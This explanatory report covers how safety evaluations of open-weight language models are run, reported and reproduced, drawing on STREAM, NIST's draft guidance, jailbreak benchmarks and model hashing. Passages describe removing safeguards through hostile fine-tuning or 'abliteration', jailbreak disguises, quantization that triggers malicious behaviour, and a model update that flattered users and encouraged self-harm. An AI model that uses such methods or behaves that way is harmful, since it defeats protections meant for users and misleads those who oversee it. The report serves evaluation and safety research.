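# Reporting Standards for Safety Benchmark Evaluations of Open-Weight Models

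## What a safety evaluation report is, and what open weights change

A safety evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or safeguards. The report describes how the model behaved and what the evaluators conclude. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text using billions of numerical parameters, called weights, whose values are set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also require the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

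Safety evaluation reports have no settled form yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices in AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### One prompt, from benchmark to conclusion

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests together with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, an invented benchmark on fraud contains 200 requests, each of which is an item. Request 87 reads: "Write a text message that looks as if it comes from my neighbour's bank and gets her to send me her PIN."

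The evaluators download a checkpoint, a saved set of a model's weights, and load it on their own machine. If it does not fit in memory, they may use quantization, which stores or runs the weights at lower numerical precision. This saves memory but can change the outputs. Software called a harness then sends each test item to the model, gives it whatever tools the test allows and records the answer. Someone must also choose the wording around the item, the computing budget and how random the model's word choices are. Elicitation is the use of such choices, and sometimes further training, to bring out what a model can do.

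The model replies with a warning about fraud, followed by a usable message. A person, a program or another language model then grades the reply. For a mixed answer like this, the wording of the scoring rule determines the score. Item 87 fails if any usable text counts as unsafe, but passes if the only test is whether the first sentence contains a refusal. The run record includes the settings, the output, any errors and the score.

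Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 36 of the 200 items. The report's table then lists 18%, which is a measured result: a count or score that comes directly from run records by a stated rule. The evaluators may add that the rate for similar requests is probably between 13% and 23%. That range is a derived estimate, because calculating it requires a statistical model. In the summary, they write that the model is safe enough for a bank's customer helpline. This is an interpretive claim, a statement about risk, safety or capability that goes beyond the measured results, and checking individual answers can't settle it. The 18% may also understate how often the model gives unsafe answers. If its training data included the 200 requests, each paired with an example refusal, the model will probably do better on them than on similar new requests. Evaluators call this contamination, which means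 exposure of a model to test items or answers before or during the test.

### Three kinds of safety benchmark

The fraud benchmark measures compliance with harmful requests, but many safety benchmarks measure something else, and a high score means something different in each type of evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, separates capability evaluations (how well a model performs certain tasks), propensity evaluations (how likely it is to behave in a certain way) and safeguard testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

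A high score on a dangerous-capability benchmark, such as one that tests skill at breaking into computer systems, is cause for concern, but a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The Network's guidance warns that poor elicitation can hide abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. Refusals can hide them too, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Evaluators who want an upper bound on a model's abilities may have to rework their prompts until it stops refusing.

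Benchmarks of harmful compliance, or of other bad behaviour, usually yield a rate, and some also yield a severity. Two models could give harmful answers that are equally bad on average, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one complies with 2% of harmful requests and the other with 90%. Multiplying compliance by severity gives 0.016 for the first and 0.72 for the second, a 45-fold difference that can't be seen from severity alone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore reports the refusal rate and the severity of the remaining answers as a pair. Even when refusal rates are equal, the amount of harmful content can differ. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares a 0.9 refusal rate on sexual content with a 0.9 refusal rate on violence and extremism. After multiplying the failure rates by how often people send such requests, it finds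 that the expected frequencies of harmful content differ by an order of magnitude.

Resistance to attack is a matter of change under pressure. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 plainly hazardous prompts to eight open-weight systems, then disguised the same prompts with known jailbreak techniques and put them again. Their headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

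Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three systems of 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. If every system counts equally, the five larger ones averaged close to zero. A large gap is bad, but a small one is hard to interpret, because a model that answers every harmful request, disguised or plain, also has a gap of zero. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised prompt, quirks of the grader, and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak regardless of its content. They advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is "vacuously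 safe".

Some benchmarks with "safety" in their description do not fit the scheme neatly, because they test how well a model judges someone else's conduct. R-Judge consists of 571 records of AI agents (models that act through tools), and the model under test has to label each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) considers a dummy program that always answers "unsafe". It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, equals the share of unsafe records in the set, 0.527. The usual F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690, which placed the dummy above five of 21 real models. Balanced accuracy, which also credits correct answers on safe records, gives it 0.5, the same as random guessing.

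*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares four agent benchmarks and finds that their safety rankings diverge. A claim such as "model A is safer than model B" should therefore include the benchmark's name.

### Who writes the reports, and who relies on them

Developers publish results with their models, in technical reports or in shorter documents called model cards. An internal assessment, sometimes called an internal audit, is a developer's own evaluation of its model and the risk it poses. Government institutes run their own tests. NIST (2026) lists four lines of work at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation: general capabilities; dual-use capabilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains; rapid evaluations of Chinese frontier models; and the resistance of agents to new attacks. Independent evaluators range from consortia such as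 MLCommons to research teams. In an external review, an outside body examines a developer's internal assessment, with or without running new tests of its own.

Readers of safety evaluation reports have different needs. Maple and colleagues have procurement, release decisions and regulatory reporting in mind. Regulators' interest is partly legal. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation duties under the EU AI Act that have applied to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. A company choosing a chatbot mostly needs to know how the model usually behaves, while an official worried about weapons needs to know the worst it can plausibly do. The International Network therefore suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, both of which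 can be calculated from the same run records.

### What open weights change

The great advantage of open weights is that outsiders can test the same model. With a closed model, they send text to a company's service, which may add hidden instructions, filters and other programs. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of 121 models on 46 tests, ran the open-weight models locally but had to reach the closed ones through their owners' interfaces. A company may also change the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 part, because OpenAI no longer offers either version of that model. A downloaded checkpoint doesn't change, but Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to note when and where they downloaded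 it and, if they can, to keep a copy, since a developer may replace or withdraw the file.

The name of an open-weight model can refer to many different versions of it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, lists fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization, pruning (removing parts of the network) and merging among the ways users alter released weights. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, reports more than 8,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", jargon for a model that someone has altered to stop it refusing. Differences can also be unintentional, because hardware and software versions affect outputs, and companies that host the same open-weight model may run it at different precision or accept different lengths of input. Two evaluators can therefore report different but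 correct scores for what they both call the same model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also spend as long as they like trying to remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable any filter outside the model, so a test of the model with its filter may not describe the system a downloader runs. Safeguards inside the weights last only a little longer. From their reading of the literature, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when people other than their inventors attack them, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A score for the released checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how modified versions will behave. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten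 widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found tests of this kind of tampering for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that a lack of documentation does not prove that a developer did nothing.

Developers also cannot recall open weights once they release them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report has over 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but it cannot reach the copies people already have and has no central view of how they use them. Errors in the safety report are therefore more serious, because a material change, meaning a correction that could alter a conclusion or a decision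 based on the report, may come too late to reverse the release.

### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Repeating a test can mean three things. Someone can recount the 36 unsafe answers in the existing run records for the fraud benchmark, which catches mistakes in the arithmetic or the table. Someone can load the same checkpoint, send it the same 200 items and collect new answers, which also exposes flukes and missing settings. Or someone can write 200 new requests about fraud and see whether the rate is still near 18%. Only this third method gives any indication of whether the finding applies to fraud requests in general or just to the original 200, and it is where contamination would show.

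Checks also differ in the computing and data they require. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of language models and brain data, comes with a public bundle of results from which anyone can recompute every statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor. Regenerating that bundle from the checkpoints requires a graphics processor and outside benchmark data, and the team has not released the checkpoints from four of its training runs.

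A new run will rarely match the old one word for word. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes that a repeat succeeds if its result falls within margins set beforehand, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. If several runs of the fraud benchmark averaged 18% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a repeat would succeed with any result from 15% to 21%.

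Established definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" conflict. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each gather their own data. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), uses "reproducibility" when an independent group uses the original authors' materials and "replicability" when it develops its own. A new run of the 200 items with the original harness would be reproduction under the ACM's definitions, but replication under those in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), because the answers are new. The ACM also swapped its two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so an older paper may use them the other way round. Repeats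 with commercial models that have changed in the meantime fit neither ACM definition, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025). It is safer to state what someone repeated and with which materials. "Verified" should mean that someone recomputed or repeated a result, and that the report states who did so and how.

Repeating a safety evaluation requires the test prompts as well as the model's weights. MLCommons keeps its jailbreak prompts private, partly so that developers cannot train on them and partly because they would help attackers. An outsider who has all eight systems therefore still cannot repeat its run, although authorised auditors can inspect the prompts and records under controlled conditions.

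Few developers have adapted their evaluations to any of this. In May 2026, the research institute RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues), a review of 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices that the review proposes for such models, and most met none.

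## What the reporting checklists require

A reporting checklist lists what evaluators should disclose so that readers can judge their results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, such as skill at troubleshooting virology experiments. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The team started from an older checklist by team member Luca Righetti and revised its drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The team expects much of STREAM to apply to other subjects, including cybersecurity.

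### STREAM's six groups of criteria

The three criteria on threat relevance require evaluators to connect the test to a real-world danger. Evaluators must name the capability they are measuring, the kind of attacker they are considering and how that attacker would misuse the model. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, who are trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. An evaluator who chose them afterwards could see a result of 58% and then decide that the danger starts at 60%. Finally, evaluators must include a sample item and answer, redacted if necessary, so that readers can judge whether a test of "weapons knowledge" requires planning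 or only the recall of textbook facts.

A threshold may help rule out a capability without being able to confirm it. Suppose novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills. A model that scores lower probably can't give expert help in a real laboratory, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers, but one that scores higher might be able to and needs further tests.

Nine criteria deal with how evaluators built, graded and scored the test. Three apply only to human graders and three only to model graders, so few evaluations need all nine. Evaluators must report the number of items, the answer format, any departure from the benchmark designers' method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If they used part of a longer test, they must explain how they picked the items. For human graders, they must report the graders' qualifications, how they recruited them, how closely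 the graders agreed, and how the graders settled disagreements. For a model grader, they must report which model it was, what instructions it received, and whether anyone compared its scores with those of experts or another automated grader.

These details help readers spot scores that are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model under test. For example, a grader that accepts only one unit of measurement will mark correct answers in other units wrong, and a model grader may favour answers from its own model family.

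The elicitation criteria exist because a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the evaluators made too little effort to draw the ability out. Evaluators must state which version of the model they tested and whether it is the one the developer released. They must list the active safeguards, describe how hard they tried to get past them, and give the prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training they used. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. In two tests from an OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities.

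For performance, evaluators must report suitable summary statistics (usually the mean and the maximum), a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. If they tried no other conditions, they must say so. STREAM illustrates this last requirement with an invented results table, in which the same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger computing budget and the evaluators keep the best of five attempts. A developer that reported only the first figure would leave out a 16-point gain that users could obtain themselves.

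Five criteria cover baselines, the scores that readers compare with the model's. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models were roughly 67% accurate on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Readers can't tell from that number alone whether a chemistry student would have scored 30% or 90%. Under STREAM, evaluators who use a human baseline must disclose how many people took the test, their expertise, their scores, and how much time and help they had. Poorly motivated or rushed experts score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

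Evaluators without a human baseline must explain its absence and offer another point of comparison. A developer whose model is behind the frontier may show that a stronger model scores higher, which is an easy option for many open-weight developers. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to score below the current leader, the acceptable score will rise every time the leader improves, without anyone assessing whether that level is dangerous.

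The last five criteria concern interpretation. Developers must state their conclusion about risk, the evidence for it and what results would have overturned it. They must also disclose any serious disagreement among the people who judged the results, and how long those people had to do so before release. McCaslin and colleagues point to past releases in which evaluators had only days or even hours.

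Developers must also predict how much better the model may perform in the next three to six months as users find new ways to prompt and equip it. For open-weight models, whose developers cannot tighten the safeguards on downloaded copies, STREAM adds a second forecast for 12 to 24 months ahead.

### How STREAM scores a report

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller standard. A report earns 0.5 points if it contains everything in the minimum, 1 point if it also contains all or most of the rest of the fuller standard, and 0 otherwise. Assessors grade every benchmark in the report separately, except on the interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole report.

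On the invented fraud benchmark, the model gave unsafe answers to 36 of 200 requests. Under the uncertainty criterion, evaluators who report "Probably between 13% and 23%" earn nothing, because they haven't given a confidence level. Reporting "18% (95% confidence interval: 13% to 23%)" earns 0.5, and adding "from one run of all 200 items" raises the score to the full point.

Only information in the report itself counts. If the benchmark's original paper contains expert scores but the developer leaves them out of the report, the developer loses the points. This strict rule lets readers find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues give half points to recognise honest effort, but they consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

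### Details too dangerous to publish

A detailed account of how evaluators got past a model's refusals also shows readers how to do it. STREAM therefore lets developers withhold sensitive details without losing points, as long as they give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and say so in the report. The body must supply a statement about what it received. For example, a developer might withhold its jailbreak prompts and publish an institute's judgment that they were as strong as any known attack.

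STREAM calls only for a statement from an outside body that is "relevant to this information", so the statement's value depends on its wording. "We received the prompts" confirms delivery, "We read the prompts and consider them up to date" is an expert opinion, and "We ran the prompts on the released model, and refusals fell from 70% to 4%" is evidence that somebody repeated the test. A useful statement would therefore specify what the outside body received and what it did with it.

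Open weights strengthen the case for secrecy because a published jailbreak will keep working on copies that people have already downloaded. But they also weaken it, since outsiders who have the weights can devise their own attacks and compare the results, so they need not rely entirely on the statement.

### Three reports measured against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the criteria to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it. They were among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to grade, so the industry as a whole would probably have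 scored worse.

For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Gemini's report had only one initial grader, for lack of time. The researchers also sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams, who could object before the grades became final. Reed and colleagues admit that the grading involved some subjectivity, and all three graders had helped write the standard.

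No report came close to meeting every criterion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Google DeepMind alone gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave. Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the reports and counted 16 of 23 criteria as at least partly met, including eight fully met. A developer could therefore improve its reports a good deal by adopting practices its competitors already use.

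None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Most notably, they omitted sample test items, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of which results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, revealing commercial secrets or contaminating future models with test material. But publishing a single item carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark, and developers can black out the name of a pathogen. Leaving out sample items matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps needed to make them, so readers couldn't tell whether answering them required factual recall or planning.

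Two other cases show how an omission can change what readers believe. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, as if there had been no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct option, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier test may simply have been unable to register the improvement. OpenAI did state which version it had used, but not what the choice might do to the result. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have cited it.)

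Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was as good as an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They explain in a note that the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. Anyone who looked only at the chart would probably overestimate Gemini.

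Because all three models are closed, these grades are weak evidence of how open-weight developers would do. RAND's review of 37 open-weight families applied four practices of its own, so its results aren't directly comparable. With an open-weight model and a public benchmark, outsiders can fill some of the gaps by rerunning the test under different settings or calculating a missing confidence interval. But they can't tell from the weights whether the safety team disagreed, how long it had to think or what it would have counted as a dangerous result. For open-weight models, the interpretation criteria may therefore depend most on the developer's cooperation.

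### NIST's draft guidance

The US government's guidance covers more subjects. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). It is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who run evaluations at developers, companies that use AI, or outside evaluators. It groups its practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

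The opening stage covers issues that evaluators can easily skip. For example, the fraud benchmark measures whether a model helps scammers. A bank that wants a chatbot for its helpline might pick this benchmark because it is about fraud, even though the bank may be more interested in whether the chatbot gives customers sound advice. Care in the later stages would not fix that mismatch.

The draft recommends using canary strings when running a test, according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language security blog. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark designers place in their test files. If a model can reproduce it, the files were probably in its training data. DCOD also describes fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens (units of text) for everything an agent reads and writes, so that one system can't beat another merely by using more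 computing power. Evaluators should document settings such as the randomness of the model's word choices and the amount of reasoning it may do. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method for calculating uncertainty.

The draft concentrates on capabilities, although its introduction notes that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. That focus is a drawback for safety, because an average score can hide how consistently a model behaves. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 18% of the fraud requests in a single run. One always fails on the same 36 requests and refuses the other 164, so an attacker who tries every request ten times still succeeds with only 18% of them. The other has an independent 18% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, so the attacker's chance of getting at least one unsafe answer to a given request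 in ten tries is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Evaluators need repeated runs to tell these models apart.

NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 but did not plan to publish them, so the only public comments are those that commenters released themselves. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations published its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The coalition praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand the framework.

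No final version of AI 800-2 had been found by late November 2026. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had moved on to uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model than without one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about these studies. STREAM has only preliminary advice on them.

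### Where the checklists differ

The third document, the *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is narrower than its title suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance. The network's ten members include Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States.

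| | STREAM | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | NAAIMES guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Automated benchmarks of language models and agents | Automated evaluations |
| Choosing or building the test | Evaluators disclose what they did | Advice on objectives and choice of benchmark | Building new evaluations is out of scope |
| Tests of AI agents | Evaluators disclose tools, software and success criteria | Included | Out of scope, though many practices apply |
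| Refusal tests and attacks on safeguards | Red-teaming is out of scope | Focus on capabilities; many practices also suit robustness | Out of scope, even when automated |
| Interpretation | Five criteria, including forecasts and internal disagreements | A stage on analysis and reporting | Out of scope |

None of the three deals directly with the fraud benchmark or any other test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. STREAM comes closest to what readers of such a test would need, because it requires evaluators to explain their grading and their attempts to get past refusals, but it was designed for tests of knowledge and skill. Evaluators reporting on refusals would have to adapt it, for example by basing "rule out" thresholds on the rate of harmful answers instead of a score for expertise.

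Other proposals cover what STREAM's criteria omit. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards, a format in which evaluators report their own constraints, such as limited computing power or access to data, and any independent review of their work. Another format, the Foundation Model Transparency Report, includes the publication of evaluation code and outside evaluators' findings. Code is especially useful with open weights because an outsider who has both can repeat the run without guessing the settings.

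### Full marks for a poor evaluation

A developer could get a perfect STREAM score for a bad evaluation. It could run each benchmark once, have another model grade the answers without checking that grader, make no attempt to get past refusals, try no alternative settings, and give its safety team two hours to study the results before release. It would lose no points for these choices as long as it reported the number of runs and the two hours, and briefly explained why it didn't check the grader, try to get past refusals or test other settings.

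McCaslin and colleagues accept this objection. They grade the reporting, not the test, and write that a report can comply even if its evaluation is "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have the information to discover the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe. The objection therefore applies to the score but not to the disclosures behind it. A buyer learns almost nothing about the model from "28 out of 28", but has good reason to distrust the result after reading "we did not validate the grader". A careful team can also score too low, because it loses points if it puts its expert scores in a separate paper.

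A harder problem is that none of the 28 questions in STREAM's summary checklist covers contamination. In a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the side of caution. In a refusal test, it tends to make the model look safer than it is. A developer that adapted STREAM for refusal tests without adding a question about contamination could therefore publish a complete report with a falsely reassuring score.

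A checklist cannot prevent deception. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's deliberate manipulation of diesel emissions tests as an example of why safety claims need transparency, but a company willing to rig a test could also lie on a checklist. An independent measurement would expose the deception, and open weights allow anyone with enough computing power to attempt one. To do so, outsiders must be sure that they have the same model that was originally tested. STREAM requires evaluators to state which version they tested, but not to provide a way to confirm that a downloaded file is that version.

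## Showing which model was tested

A developer may use one name for several versions of a model. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 13 August it released the official DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is a different model. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page for software developers, lists scores for both. The preview scored 52.7 on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybergym, and the August release scored 83.3. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the preview scored 12.8 and the August release scored 62.7. NVIDIA describes the harness and settings only for the August release, so different test conditions may account for some of the gap. Even so, anyone who applied the preview's Cybergym score to the August release would probably underestimate that model's cybersecurity capabilities.

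DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.65 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,650 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Many evaluators therefore use a host, a company that runs open-weight models and sells access to them, and the choice of host can greatly affect their scores. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition 32 times per host. Typical scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest came from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because an old version of its serving software, the program that runs the model, ignored requests for high reasoning effort. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

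### What to record

A report should give enough detail for someone else to assemble the same system. For the invented fraud benchmark, the record might look like this:

| Detail | Invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and revision | examplelab/helper-9B, revision 4f2c91e, downloaded 3 June 2026 | A developer can replace files without changing the model's name |
| Hashes of the weight files | One SHA-256 hash for each of four files | Readers can check their own copy |
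| Tokenizer | The file from the same revision | It sets how text becomes tokens |
| Chat template | The file from the same revision, unedited | It marks who is speaking |
| Precision | 16-bit, no quantization | Lower precision can change answers |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.11.0 | Programs differ in defaults and faults |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 | Small numerical differences can change a word |
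| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, at most 2,000 tokens | They control how varied and how long the answers are |

Temperature sets how random the model's word choices are. Top-p limits each choice to the most likely tokens, here those with a combined probability of 95%. The record should also cover safeguards and any further training.

Most of this takes little space. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a paper on network software, gives each model one row in an appendix, with its repository, precision, revision and download date. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running quantized models on ordinary processors, also recommends recording the exact filename, size and hash, and machine details such as the processor, memory and compiler. Evaluators who use a router, a service that passes requests to many hosts, should log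 which host answered each request. Bruckner (2026) did this in *One Token Is Enough* for 326,047 responses from OpenRouter.

The chat template is easy to overlook because it is a short script that comes with the weights. It wraps each message in markers that show the model who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of how well Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called outside tools when run on the serving program vLLM. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful calls, but the engineer's copy made only 218. The main fault was that vLLM dropped a setting the template needed. Prompts therefore lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the user's text instead of replying. After Moonshot corrected the template and its settings, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives 1,007 in a table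 and 971 in the text).

This repair did not change the weights, so comparing hashes could not have distinguished the faulty copy from the repaired one. In a refusal test, the same fault could raise or lower the score, because a grader might treat a rambling continuation as harmless or as a failure to refuse. The repaired copy still did worse than Moonshot's service, partly because the service has an extra component that stops the model from calling tools the user has not offered.

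Serving programs can produce different outputs even when none of them is faulty. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five of them with a reference program, using five open-weight models and four benchmarks. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosted models by TokenRhythm Technologies, these experiments show that the choice of program can change outputs even when weights and sampling settings stay the same.

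### Matching the hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An outsider can therefore download the model, calculate its hashes and compare them with those in the report. If the hashes match, the downloaded copy is identical to the one tested, even if it came from another website and the original repository has disappeared. *MemVanta* recommends making this comparison before running any benchmark.

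A matching hash does not prove that the evaluator ran the model it identifies. An evaluator could copy the right hash from the repository and then load the wrong file by mistake. Some serving programs can also quantize a model as they load it, so the file on disk may be the 16-bit original while the model in memory runs at 4 bits. The run record should therefore include the serving program's log of what it loaded and at what precision.

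A matching hash also does not show that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of non-functional quantized models in public collections, distinguishes between whether someone can reproduce a file exactly and whether it works. A faulty conversion still has a valid hash, and everyone who downloads it will get the same faulty model.

Hashes can differ even when every parameter is the same, as happens when the weights are split into a different number of files. Quantization changes both the parameters and the hashes, so a quantized file's hash can't show which original it came from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which addresses this problem, cites ggufpacker, a tool that stores the recipe for a quantized file and checks that different machines produce exactly the same bytes from it. With the original's hash and the recipe, an outsider could rebuild the quantized file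 and confirm where it came from.

A quantized model may behave less safely than its source, sometimes because someone designed it to. *Broken on Arrival* cites research in which quantization itself triggers malicious behaviour. A safety score for the 16-bit original would not reveal this, even if its hash were correct.

### Reproducing a known score

Outsiders can't hash files on a host's computers, but they can send the host a benchmark for which they already know the score the model should get. Moonshot publishes tests for this purpose. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes the first version, which focused on tool calls and was a response to inconsistent performance across hosts. Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with the model Kimi K2.6.

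Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains what prompted the broader version. After the release of K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. It made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. But it then found a stark difference between its service and an outside host on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread. Users could not easily tell whether a poor score came from the model or from how it was run.

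The Verifier has six tests, each aimed at particular faults:

- A preliminary check confirms that the host enforces the required settings. A host must pass it before going on to the benchmarks.
- OCRBench, which takes five minutes, gives a quick check of how the host handles images.
- MMMU Pro uses varied images to test whether the host prepares them correctly.
- AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, requires long answers. These can expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short answers hide.
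- A tool-call test measures whether the model uses tools at the right times and in the right format.
- SWE-Bench tests programming over many steps. Moonshot has not released its version because it depends on a private test environment.

Moonshot publishes reference scores from its own service for three of these tests: 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME2025 (averaged over 32 attempts) and 78.8 on the visual part of MMMU Pro. It also gives the temperature, top-p and maximum answer length for each. A full run of the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a small research team may have to run only a few of them.

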